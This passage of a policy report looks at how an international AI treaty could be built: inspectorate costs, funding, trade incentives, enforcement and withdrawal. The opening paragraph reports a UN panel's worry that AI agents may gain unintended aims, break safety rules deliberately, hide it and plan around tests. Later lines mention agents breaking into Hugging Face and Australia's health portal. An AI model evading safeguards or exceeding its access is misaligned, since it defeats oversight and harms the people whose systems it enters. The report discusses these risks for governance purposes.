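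The panel's default explanation is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more serious concern is that current training methods may give agents unintended aims, and that such agents may deliberately break safety rules and hide it. Better containment would address the cybersecurity failures, but agents with unintended aims would cast doubt on any safeguard they can understand and plan around, including the tests a treaty would rely on. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, nor does it treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

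The panel's mandate is too narrow for a treaty. It covers only non-military AI, and the panel's reports may not prescribe policy, so it could not recommend a threshold. The panel also depends on companies for evidence. In its preliminary report in July, it warned that safety tools often rely on limited test data that companies choose to disclose, according to Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*. Guterres has encouraged experts from AI laboratories to engage with the panel, the Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reported, but they have no duty to do so.

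The Montreal Protocol's technical panel, the TEAP, has a stronger position because the parties ask it specific questions. They told it to estimate how much money developing countries would need in the next round of funding, so that they could decide on the amount. The parties to an AI treaty could likewise ask their scientists how much compute a given capability now requires, and oblige developers to supply the data.

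The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the UN's forum for governments. According to *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026), the first session, in Geneva in July, attracted more than 4,000 participants and representatives of 170 countries, and the second will be in New York in 2027. The Dialogue's membership is as broad as that of any conference of parties, but its members have nothing to vote on.

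The scientific panel also has no formal channel into the Dialogue's negotiations. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), written with Costa Rica's technology minister, calls for one before the next session and proposes a trust fund so that poorer countries can afford to take part. Neither measure would cost much or require a treaty.

The network of national testing institutes that came out of the Seoul summit is the closest thing to an inspectorate. It began work in November 2024 with members from nine countries and the EU, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya but not China. The members have jointly tested the same models to find out why their results differ, which a treaty's evaluators would also have to do. But their access to unreleased models generally depends on the developer's consent, which the developer can withdraw.

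Mills reports that China's World AI Cooperation Organization started in July 2026 with 29 signatories. If that organisation developed its own scientific and testing bodies, a treaty organisation would have to merge two sets of bodies or recognise both.

### Calls for an agency like the IAEA

OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that the most powerful AI would eventually need something like the IAEA. In June 2026 Sam Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. A week earlier Anthropic had said that slowing global development would probably be good, if it were possible.

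The companies' position makes commercial sense, because a developer that slows down loses customers to its competitors unless they slow down too. The companies also give up nothing by supporting an agency that does not exist, so their statements are weak evidence of what either would accept from an inspector.

Norway's prime minister compared the institution proposed in the September call to the IAEA, and Guterres urged UN members to explore creating it. The main obstacle is the United States, which at the Security Council in September rejected central control of AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), 128 of the 194 speeches at that month's General Assembly mentioned AI, compared with five speeches four years earlier, but governments that mention a risk may not agree to inspections.

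There are also good reasons to think AI needs a different kind of agency from the IAEA. IAEA inspectors account for the fissile material that every nuclear bomb requires, but a finished AI model can be copied without using up any material they could measure. Nuclear plants also take years to build, while the UN panel thinks the problem is already moving from AI models to agents, whose failures can spread across borders. Panel member Qinghua Lu recommends learning from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, which manage risk through incident reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards. She adds that these methods may not be enough for more capable agents.

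Aviation also offers a cheaper design. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments supervise their airlines, rather than inspecting the airlines itself, and other countries can refuse flights from a state that does badly. An AI body could audit national testing institutes in the same way with perhaps a few dozen staff.

This should work for testing and incident reporting. It would be weak for a cap on training because the government under audit might be cheating. A government might well want its own laboratory to exceed the cap, though no government wants its own airliners to crash. A treaty that limits training as well as requiring tests will need inspectors who can check the computing themselves.

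### What 300 inspectors would cost

The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, including €171.4 million to run nuclear verification. The agency has about 350 inspectors, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*. That is about €490,000 per inspector, which also pays for travel, laboratories, cameras and analysts. The OPCW is smaller, with about 500 staff and a budget of roughly €80 million in recent years.

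The table scales the IAEA's costs to an AI inspectorate of 300 people.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The IAEA's cost per inspector | €147 million |
| Administration | The IAEA's overhead of €94.6 million, shared among its programmes by size | €41 million |
| Higher pay | An extra €150,000 for each inspector, to compete with AI companies | €45 million |
| Computing | 1,000 chips at about $31,000 each, replaced every four years, plus electricity | €10 million |
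| Total | | €243 million |

An estimate based on the OPCW, which spends about €160,000 per employee, is lower. If each of the 300 inspectors needed two support staff, the 900 employees would cost €144 million. A range of €150 million to €250 million a year therefore seems reasonable. The biggest uncertainties are the number of IAEA inspectors, which comes from a press report, and the extra pay, which is a guess. Leading AI companies pay some researchers millions, and €150,000 would not attract those people.

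The IAEA's regular budget also understates what verification costs. It covers inspections, but the agency increasingly relies on voluntary contributions to improve its equipment and methods. Across all its work, the agency listed €159.4 million of activities for 2026 that the regular budget does not fund.

Nuclear inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023, or about 40 days per inspector, according to Nuclear Engineering International. At that rate, 300 AI inspectors could spend 12,000 days a year at data centres. If each visit took five people two days, the inspectors could visit 300 sites every three months, often enough for the 90-day checks that would stop a mid-sized cluster from completing a forbidden run. But if the treaty required one inspector at each site every day of the year, they could cover only about 33.

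The total is about 0.05% of the $527 billion that analysts expected the largest cloud companies to invest in 2026.

Governments may still refuse to let the budget grow. The IAEA's secretariat asked for enough to keep up with inflation in 2026 and 2027, but members froze the budget in cash terms. They did so even though the agency had gained 20 members in ten years and was overseeing a record amount of nuclear material. The compute used for notable AI models has been growing about fourfold a year, so inspectors on a frozen budget would soon fall far behind. Negotiators could avoid this by linking the budget to the number of chips parties declare.

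### Paying for compliance

Some countries would have trouble meeting their obligations even if they wanted to. The Montreal Protocol deals with this through its Multilateral Fund, which industrialised countries pay into and developing countries draw on.

The fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning what a country or company spends to obey the treaty beyond what it would otherwise have spent. If a refrigerator factory needs $3 million of new equipment to stop using a banned chemical, and the change saves it $1 million, the incremental cost is $2 million. The fund also excluded factories that started using the older chemicals after July 1995, so that nobody could build one just to be paid for converting it.

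An Executive Committee of seven members from developing countries and seven from industrialised ones decides which projects to fund. If the members cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can pass a decision alone. The parties to the protocol have generally avoided voting. In July 2026 UNEP recorded a warning that a contest for a seat on another committee might lead to the first vote in the protocol's 40 years.

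All the parties to the protocol set the size of the fund every three years. They agreed on $540 million for 2021–2023, according to IISD, and a record $965 million for 2024–2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). When they met in Kigali in November 2026 to negotiate funding for 2027–2029, the technical panel estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding*. The panel expects needs to fall to $600–700 million by 2033–2035, as countries finish replacing the chemicals.

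The United States has complained that the Multilateral Fund's last three-year total was too high and that the fund's committee was unlikely to approve much more than half of it, the Environmental Investigation Agency reported. The fund's own figures give this some support. It approved $138.2 million in projects in 2025, while a third of the three-year total would be $322 million. But approvals vary from year to year, and slow approval by the committee does not prove that countries need less money.

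An AI compliance fund could pay for monitoring equipment in data centres, teams to receive incident reports and software to screen DNA orders. If a country was already planning a $500 million data centre and the treaty's equipment added $5 million, the fund would pay the $5 million. Many of its grants would be small. Giving 100 countries $2 million a year each for a testing and incident team would cost $200 million, less than the yearly average of the Multilateral Fund's current budget. Unlike the ozone fund, it would have no obvious end date, because new models would keep needing new tests.

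### Widening access to AI

Under the incremental-cost rule, a country with no data centres to monitor would receive almost nothing. Many such countries want the treaty to bring them computing power and training, and may not sign otherwise. Providing these requires a different kind of fund, because its purpose would be to build new capacity.

*Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (Guterres, United Nations, 2025) proposes a Global Fund for AI that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and concentrate on countries with the least capacity. Over two to four years, it would help them acquire basic computing power, data, skills and a national AI strategy. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy. The fund would close once it had met its goals. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and recipients would guide it, and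 independent experts would assess the projects.

The report suggests releasing some of the money only as countries reach agreed milestones. It takes this idea from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. The method is harder to apply to AI. A clinic can count the patients it treats, but a country could reach every milestone by buying chips and training engineers, and then lose the engineers to emigration.

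Guterres has since set the target at $3 billion, which he described as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to the United Nations. In July 2026 the president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, said it was too early to discuss figures, according to Donmez. On 23 November Guterres still described the fund as something he had proposed, WAM (2026) reported. The UN therefore has a target but no working fund to receive pledges. Its related network for sharing expertise is further along, with 27 centres in five regions.

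Donors are meanwhile spending through their own channels. South Korea pledged $20 million in November to an Asian Development Bank trust fund that will support an AI centre in South Korea, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea pledges $20 mil. to ADB fund for AI projects* (2026). The United Arab Emirates has a $1 billion initiative for AI in Africa that also aims to create business for Emirati technology companies. More than 10% of that money is now in use, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026). These programmes may do a lot of good, but a recipient's access depends on its relations with the donor, not on whether it follows safety rules.

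A treaty could make access conditional on compliance, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does with civilian nuclear technology. Negotiators should still keep the access fund's accounts separate from the inspectorate's, because the fund could be ten times larger than the inspectorate's budget and a dispute over its size should not delay the inspectors' pay.

### Assessed contributions, gifts and levies

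| | Assessed contributions | Voluntary gifts | Levy on chips or compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Every party, by an agreed scale | Willing governments, companies and foundations | Chip buyers or data centre owners |
| Precedent | IAEA regular budget | Global Environment Facility | Oil spill compensation funds |
| Main advantage | Every party has a legal duty to pay | Quick to start | Income grows with the industry |
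| Main danger | Late payment and frozen budgets | Money stops or comes with conditions | Legislatures reject it |
| Best use | Inspections and administration | Experiments and access to AI | Access to AI, and later inspections |

The IAEA bases its members' contributions on the UN's scale, which reflects national income and gives poor countries a discount. According to the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025), the largest contributor pays a base rate of 25% and the 21 smallest pay 0.001% each, or about €4,000 a year. Some members still get a discount on the cost of inspections, and 32 others make up the difference.

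On this scale, the United States would pay about €61 million a year for the AI inspectorate and China about €47 million. Parties could instead divide the cost by computing power, so that those with the most to inspect paid the most. The United States has 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The American contribution would then triple to €182 million and the Chinese contribution would fall to €36 million. That may be fair, but it would be difficult to get through Congress. An organisation that got three-quarters of its income from one government would also be reluctant to offend it.

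A legal duty to pay does not guarantee payment. On 1 December 2025 members owed the UN $1.586 billion in regular dues, according to IISD. Four weeks later the General Assembly approved a 2026 budget of $3.45 billion, cutting funding by about 15% and staff by nearly 19% (Scoop, *General Assembly Approves $3.45 Billion UN Regular Budget For 2026*, 2025). The UN's main sanction is suspending a state's vote in the General Assembly once it owes two years' dues, so a large contributor can withhold money for a long time without losing its vote.

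An AI organisation would need its own budget, separate from the UN's, and a reserve that could cover perhaps a year of inspections. It could also charge states for inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes states that own chemical weapons pay for verifying their destruction, unless the Executive Council decides otherwise.

Voluntary funding is no safer. Governments gave the Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects in developing countries, a record $5.33 billion for its previous four-year cycle, according to Down To Earth's *The world has spent 35 years funding biodiversity*. Pledges for the cycle that began in July 2026 had reached nearly $4.4 billion by October, according to allAfrica's *Global Biodiversity Fund Receives $60 Million in New Pledges*.

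Companies are even less reliable donors. The UN's Cali Fund asks firms that profit from genetic data to give 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue to conservation. It opened in February 2025 with a target of $1 billion a year. By October 2026 it had received $7,085, according to UA.News' *Cali Fund receives $7,085 against annual $1bn target*. No large pharmaceutical company had contributed.

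Guterres's report nevertheless suggests that technology platforms voluntarily give 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions to the AI fund. It compares this to the charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. But governments such as France made the ticket charge compulsory, which is probably why it worked. The Cali Fund is a better guide to what a voluntary levy would raise.

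A compulsory levy on chips could raise a lot of money at a very low rate. If half of cloud companies' $527 billion investment went on chips, a 0.1% levy would raise about $260 million a year, roughly the cost of the inspectorate, and add $31 to the price of a $31,000 chip. A 1% levy would raise $2.6 billion a year, nearly all of Guterres's target.

Collecting the levy at the factory would be awkward because most advanced chips come from Taiwan, which is not a UN member and probably could not join the treaty. Charging data centre owners would avoid that problem. The international funds that compensate victims of oil spills already work this way. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year pay the funds directly, so no legislature has to vote for the money each year, and governments only have to report who those companies are. The United States never joined the oil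 funds, however, and a president who rejects global governance of AI would be unlikely to accept an international tax on American data centres.

A levy would also give the organisation a financial interest in the industry's growth. If the parties capped training, they would cut their inspectors' income. Assessed contributions are therefore the safest source of money for inspections, at least at first, and a levy would suit the access fund better.

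### Capture by donors and companies

Most of the World Health Organization's money comes from voluntary contributions. Donors reserve many of these for particular purposes, so they can shape the organisation's priorities without winning a vote or breaking any rule. A government might similarly give an AI inspectorate generous funding for satellite images of a rival's data centres but none for visits to its own. The treaty could prevent this by barring earmarked contributions for inspections and capping each donor's share of the budget.

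Companies employ most of the people who know how to train a frontier model, and an inspector who hopes to work for OpenAI or DeepSeek in two years has a reason to be lenient. The OPCW limits most staff to seven years of service to keep its expertise fresh, but the same limit at an AI treaty organisation would send every inspector back to the job market. Longer contracts and a paid waiting period before inspectors join a company they have inspected would reduce the temptation. Paying each departing inspector a year's salary might add several million euros to the annual budget.

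Guterres's report recommends an advisory group that would let small donors and civil society contribute "without undue preponderance of commercial interests", and it recommends making contributions and decisions public. The treaty organisation should publish its own too, but this would not make donated equipment trustworthy. Nvidia could offer the inspectorate free chips and monitoring software, and a government short of money would be tempted to accept. The inspectors would then be using one company's products to check that company's customers, and China would have good reason to reject the results. The organisation should buy its own equipment and let experts from rival states take it apart.

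## Reasons to join and answers to violations

Inspectors can report that a party has cheated, but only other governments can penalize it. A state deciding whether to comply will weigh what it could gain by cheating against what it would lose if caught and how likely inspectors are to catch it.

### When compliance pays

Suppose a state gains G if it cheats undetected and loses S if inspectors catch it. If they catch it with probability p, compliance pays when:

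p × S ≥ (1 − p) × G

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 30, p must be at least 0.25, so inspectors need to catch at least one cheat in four. If other governments doubled the penalty to 60, one in seven would be enough. Mediocre inspections can therefore deter cheating if the penalties are heavy.

This condition assumes that governments punish every cheat they catch, and that a state loses its gain once caught. The table shows what happens without those assumptions if the penalty stays at 30.

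| Assumption | Compliance pays when | Detection needed if G = 10 | Detection needed if G = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments punish every cheat they catch, and the cheat loses its gain | p × S ≥ (1 − p) × G | 25% | 77% |
| Governments punish only half the cheats they catch, but all of those lose their gain | p × S/2 ≥ (1 − p) × G | 40% | 87% |
| Governments punish every cheat they catch, but the cheat keeps its gain | p × S ≥ G | 33% | Impossible |

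A state that cheats by building a forbidden AI model can keep the gain, because it still has the weights after inspectors expose it. If its leaders also believe that the model will give them a permanent lead, G may be so large that even certain detection would not deter them. President Trump has expressed roughly this belief. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that whoever wins the race for superintelligence is "the group that wins", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*.

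With a gain of that size, it would be better to detect a forbidden training run early than to rely on heavier penalties, because a state that has to stop halfway has gained much less than one with a finished model.

The model also treats G as a fact, but G is a government's belief. Leaders who thought that a superhuman system would escape their control would see little to gain from building one secretly, and evidence of that danger might influence them more than any sanction. But a government that would prefer mutual restraint may still cheat if it fears that its rival will, so inspections have to reassure honest parties as well as catch dishonest ones.

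### What members would get from each other

The simplest reward a party can get for holding back is that the other side holds back too. At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both said they would welcome slower development, according to Il Foglio's *Le medie potenze possono salvare la governance dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026). Amodei added that a binding deal in which both sides slow down would be very hard to reach.

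Trade agreements are partly self-enforcing because members can retaliate in kind against a violation. If one country breaks a tariff promise, another can bring a claim at the World Trade Organization (WTO) and eventually withdraw concessions of its own. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts this with human rights treaties, where one state gains nothing from another's compliance and has no concession to withdraw. In disarmament, a single violator can endanger everyone, so independent inspections are especially important.

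A cap on AI training, like disarmament, is hard to enforce by answering violations in kind. If China exceeded the cap, the United States could exceed it too, but that would restart the race the treaty was meant to stop. Countries without frontier developers could not respond this way at all. Parties therefore need another response, such as withholding chips, models or access to customers.

Many governments are already interested in assured access to models. According to ECFR's *Capability club*, the United States and China released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, while all other countries together released 13. After the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models in June, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to restore access for some countries or companies. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that Macron argued the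 scheme was in Washington's own interest, since nobody would buy American AI that could be shut off at any moment. A treaty could give members a right to access for as long as they complied.

Some middle powers also have something to offer in return. Dutch, South Korean and Japanese companies supply machines, memory and materials that chip factories need. The research group Forethought describes a possible "chips for frontier access" deal, in which these countries keep supplying the United States in exchange for advanced AI. It also suggests that they might one day demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal. No US government is likely to accept that, and a false alarm could start a war. Delaying exports of chipmaking equipment would be slower but much safer.

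None of this gives the United States or China much reason to accept limits on training. Both build their own frontier models, and China is ordering few of the American chips it can legally buy. Access is a better incentive for the other 190 or so countries.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade rules

The ozone negotiators used trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying out. Under the 1987 text of UNEP's *Article 4*, each party had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force. From 1993, developing countries that had joined could not export the chemicals to non-parties either. The parties also had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and then ban imports of those products from non-parties. UNEP's amended *Article 4* shows that the parties extended the import ban to each new group of chemicals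 they added to the protocol.

The trade rules were meant to persuade more countries to join and to stop factories from moving to countries without limits. Negotiators later disagreed about which aim mattered more, according to Brack, who studied the rules' history. A country that stayed out could avoid the restrictions by submitting data showing that it met the limits. This made the rules easier to defend as environmental protection, because a country could avoid the restrictions through its conduct, even if it hadn't signed.

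Every UN member eventually joined. The trade rules gave countries that wanted to sell refrigerators abroad an obvious reason to sign, but the money and extra time that developing countries received also helped.

An AI treaty could copy these rules fairly closely. Parties would not buy AI services from developers in countries that stayed out, or export advanced chips or chipmaking machines to those countries. The exemption would let Taiwan's chip factories keep trading with parties if Taiwan reported its sales and admitted inspectors.

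However, the ozone rules worked because the first countries to join made and bought most of the world's CFCs, so outsiders had more to lose from a trade cutoff than members did. If the 32 states behind the September call adopted the same rules without the United States and China, they would cut themselves off from nearly all the best models. Trade limits could bring the last holdouts into an AI treaty, but they would be a weak way to start one.

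### Making market access depend on safety tests

A group of middle powers could make a milder threat. In an October 2026 commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members set common conditions for selling AI in their markets. Developers would have to accept independent audits and testing before release. The governments would share testing facilities, and LaForge and Orr want them to agree on red lines for frontier development in time for the Geneva summit in June 2027.

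Macron's version, which the news agency dpa-AFX reported from Bridgetown, would require only agreement to the Paris Call's principles. That would be much easier to satisfy, because most leading developers have already signed such principles and a company could sign them without changing its product. The condition would have force only if governments also required test results.

The EU's AI Act shows that the basic method works. American developers follow its rules on testing and incident reports because they want European customers. A larger market would give them a stronger reason to comply, and one common test would cost them less than ten different ones.

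But the threat of losing market access can probably secure only evaluations and reports, not a cap on training. Suppose a developer earns $12 billion a year in the coalition's countries. It would presumably spend $500 million a year on tests and audits to keep that revenue, but it would not give up a model that it expected to earn $20 billion elsewhere. The threat also does not affect models that a developer or an army uses only internally, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face. And a government cannot easily bar a Chinese open-weight model that its citizens have already downloaded.

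Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, goes further and calls the pursuit of leverage over AI development unrealistic. He would rather safety advocates in middle powers work on making the use of AI go well at home. Yet he accepts that developers cannot feasibly build wholly separate products for one market. This supports the proposal, because if a company sells the same model everywhere, a test required by Japan and the EU also protects people in the United States. The drawback is that the US government would see the test as foreign interference with an American product.

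American retaliation is the biggest practical danger. The United States threatened tariffs over a carbon charge on shipping in 2025, and in June it showed that it could cut off foreign users of a model in one evening. Banks and hospitals abroad increasingly need these models to find flaws in their own software, so countries that excluded a developer would hurt themselves.

The middle powers would also have to stay together, and their record is mixed. Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* notes that nobody agrees on which countries count as middle powers, and that several of them resent the West as much as they fear the United States. But it also reports that Trump dropped his demand to own Greenland after markets fell and Europe prepared trade counter-measures. Arguing for a coalition at a meeting in Ottawa in June, one policy adviser said that "nothing would happen" if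 Canada's prime minister called for a pause, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. Brookings recommends that any such effort stay modest and aim to preserve bargaining power.

Mandatory tests fit that advice. The EU, Japan, South Korea and Canada could begin by recognising each other's evaluations, which would save developers money. They could exclude untested models only after the scheme was working. This would let them learn how much leverage they have without relying entirely on a threat.

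### What Washington and Beijing say they will accept

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council on 23 September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control", according to Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026). He saw no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures, and urged each country to make its own rules.

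Kratsios did not reject all oversight of AI. He said that the American people's representatives should make American laws, and MeriTalk reports that he pointed to the government's work with frontier laboratories on testing and to its clearing houses for repairing software flaws. He also supported international dialogue, as long as it did not lead to global governance. Democratic accountability is a serious concern, since few voters could remove the officials of a world AI agency. But national rules do not protect one country from another's developers, as when an American company's agent got into Australia's health portal. A treaty that each legislature approved and carried out through domestic law would meet part of his objection, though not his opposition to new global structures.

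China's stated position is more welcoming. It does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). At the same Security Council meeting, it called for shared global governance, as The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports. At home it regulates AI tightly, with registers of algorithms and compulsory labels on AI-generated content. The Indian Express adds that China presents AI abroad as a right of developing countries.

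A UN framework would also suit China because China has a veto in the Security Council and many allies in the General Assembly, and it would avoid joining a scheme that Washington had designed. China has not said it would accept foreign inspectors or a cap on its developers, and it did not sign the September call. As long as the United States opposes a global scheme, China can support one without giving up much, as it can with a treaty on autonomous weapons.

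Neither the United States nor China is willing to slow down. Trump promised the General Assembly not to "stifle growth" in AI and said that the United States led China "by a lot". In February, before the summer's break-ins, Il Foglio judged China more ready to cooperate on avoiding disasters, but found neither superpower prepared to discuss restraint. The two governments have since agreed on an incident channel, but not on training any model more slowly.

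Kyle Chan's forecast that an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future therefore looks right for a cap on training. According to The Straits Times, Chan also thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks. The same confidence gives Trump less reason to accept limits, because they could stop a race he expects to win.

His forecast concerns a "grand bargain" or an arms control treaty, so it does not rule out narrower agreements on testing or incident reports. Governments also change their minds. In June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected an American proposal to limit missile defences, arguing that defensive weapons save lives. Five years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences. The main change was that both countries now faced an expensive race that neither expected to win. The United States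 and China could reach the same view of AI, but AI changes a great deal in five years.

### Responding in steps

Punishment is rarely a treaty's first response to a violation, because many violations are mistakes or result from a lack of money. UNEP's *Annex V* reproduces the list of three possible responses that the Montreal Protocol's parties adopted. The parties can help a country with money, training or technology; issue a caution; or suspend the country's rights under the protocol, including its rights to trade and funding.

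A party with doubts about another's compliance writes to the secretariat and supplies evidence. Under UNEP's *Annex II* (1998), the secretariat has two weeks to send the complaint to the accused party, which normally has three months to reply. A committee of ten parties looks for a friendly solution, and the yearly meeting of all parties decides what to do.

A country can also report itself. In 1995 Russia told the other parties that it could not stop making CFCs by the January 1996 deadline. The parties restricted its CFC exports and tied international aid to its progress, and Russia closed its last CFC plants in 2000. It missed the deadline by about five years, but a harsher response might have driven it out of the protocol.

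An AI treaty could use similar steps for late reports or a poorly run testing institute, but they would be far too slow for a forbidden training run. A developer with 30,000 chips, each working at 40% of a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 96 days. The ozone procedure allows about 105 days before the accused party has to reply. Parties would need emergency measures that start automatically, as in this invented example.

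| Breach | Immediate response | If it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Late incident report | Technical help and a private warning | Published finding |
| Refusal to admit an evaluator | Other parties keep the model off their markets | Loss of access to shared models and computing |
| Chips missing from the inventory | Special inspection within three days | Halt on deliveries of new chips |
| Forbidden training run | Order to stop, and a halt on chip deliveries | Joint trade sanctions |

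The halt on deliveries would end only if the treaty's council voted to lift it, so the violator's allies could not block the halt by abstaining. Parties should also agree on the penalties in advance. Governments that negotiate sanctions during a crisis tend to weigh their own trade with the violator first. After nearly four decades of research, scholars still disagree about what makes sanctions succeed.

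Referring a violator to the UN Security Council would not help against the United States or China, the two countries that matter most, because both have a veto. If either broke the treaty, the penalty would have to come from the other and from the countries that sell the violator equipment or buy its services.

### Settling disputes

Two governments might disagree in good faith about whether generating artificial training data counts towards a threshold, or whether an update to a model requires a new evaluation. Most treaties have a clause on such disputes, under which the parties usually negotiate first, then turn to mediation or arbitration, and perhaps go to the International Court of Justice. The Court can hear a case only if both states consent, and it typically takes years to rule.

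The ozone treaties have a non-compliance procedure separate from the formal dispute clause in the Vienna Convention. Governments have relied on this procedure because it is quicker and less hostile than suing. An AI treaty could similarly send technical questions to a small panel of experts, who would have two weeks to answer, and leave compensation claims to arbitrators. If a foreign AI agent disabled a country's hospitals, that country's government would care more about its compensation claim than about the panel's answers.

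The WTO has had the strongest enforcement system. A ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, and a country that ignores one faces retaliation equal to the harm it caused. But the United States has blocked appointments to the appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. It now has no judges, so a losing country can put off a ruling indefinitely by appealing. American officials complained that the judges had exceeded their powers, and they would probably be at least as wary of an AI tribunal.

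### North Korea's exit

A party that expects to lose a dispute can also leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has an exit clause much like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention and requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, during its dispute with the IAEA over undeclared plutonium. It suspended the withdrawal that June, one day before it would have taken effect, and in 1994 agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two civilian reactors.

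The deal collapsed in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. Other members disputed this reasoning but never formally decided whether North Korea was still a party.

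North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions five days later, more than 13 years after the IAEA first reported the country. Sanctions have since made North Korea poorer without persuading it to give up its weapons, so in the compliance condition it incurred S but kept G.

For AI, a three-month notice period could be longer than the violation itself. At the same efficiency, 100,000 chips would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, so a state could announce its departure, keep its promises for two months and have the model ready soon after the treaty stopped binding it. Negotiators could make withdrawal less useful by including terms like these:

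- A party must give a year's notice, during which inspections continue.
- Chips and models that it obtained through the treaty remain under inspection after it leaves.
- Other parties stop exporting chips to it on the day it gives notice.
- Withdrawal does not cancel penalties for earlier violations.

Removing the right to leave would probably backfire, because governments accept stricter limits when they know they can withdraw, and a state determined to break a treaty can do so without withdrawing. Some withdrawals are also lawful and open. *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* records that the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on climate took effect on 27 January 2026, a year after the government gave notice. No violation had occurred, so the other parties had no grounds for penalties.

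### Evidence on whether enforcement works

The broadest evidence on these questions comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). Over ten years, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues searched 11 databases and 24,096 records for studies that measured what treaties had achieved. They found 224, according to Hoffman's account in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only 82 of these, covering 53 treaties, reported enough detail for their results to be combined statistically in a meta-analysis.

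Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties on trade and finance had generally achieved what governments intended. They found no significant effect in the intended direction in the other five fields, which were the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. Some treaties were associated with harm. Studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, to more child labour.

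Hoffman and colleagues then compared procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement in the treaties outside trade and finance. Only enforcement was associated with better results. Mathieu Poirier, a co-author, explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that enforcement meant the possibility of a specific sanction from a court, committee or other legal authority. Trade treaties worked with or without enforcement. Agreements among a handful of countries also seemed to do better than those with hundreds.

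Poirier and Hoffman conclude in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they have enforcement mechanisms. On that view, an AI treaty that relied on annual reports and goodwill would probably not be worth negotiating, and a small agreement with penalties would be the most promising option.

One good reason to be less certain is that states choose which treaties to join, so a study may credit a treaty with what its members would have done anyway, or blame it for problems that led them to sign. Political scientists were debating this long before the review. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) accepted that this selection bias was a very real problem but rejected a critic's conclusions about its implications. The same problem arises with enforcement clauses,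 because governments may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply.

The method also has limits. To compare outcomes as different as child labour and pollution, the researchers converted them to Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its margin of uncertainty. A Z-statistic shows how clearly an effect differs from zero, not how large it is, so a big study of a tiny effect can have a higher Z-statistic than a small study of a major one. The 53 treaties are a tiny share of the more than 250,000 in existence. Treaties that nearly every country has joined are especially hard to study, because few countries are left for comparison. Poirier and Hoffman themselves say that the quality and breadth of the evidence must improve.

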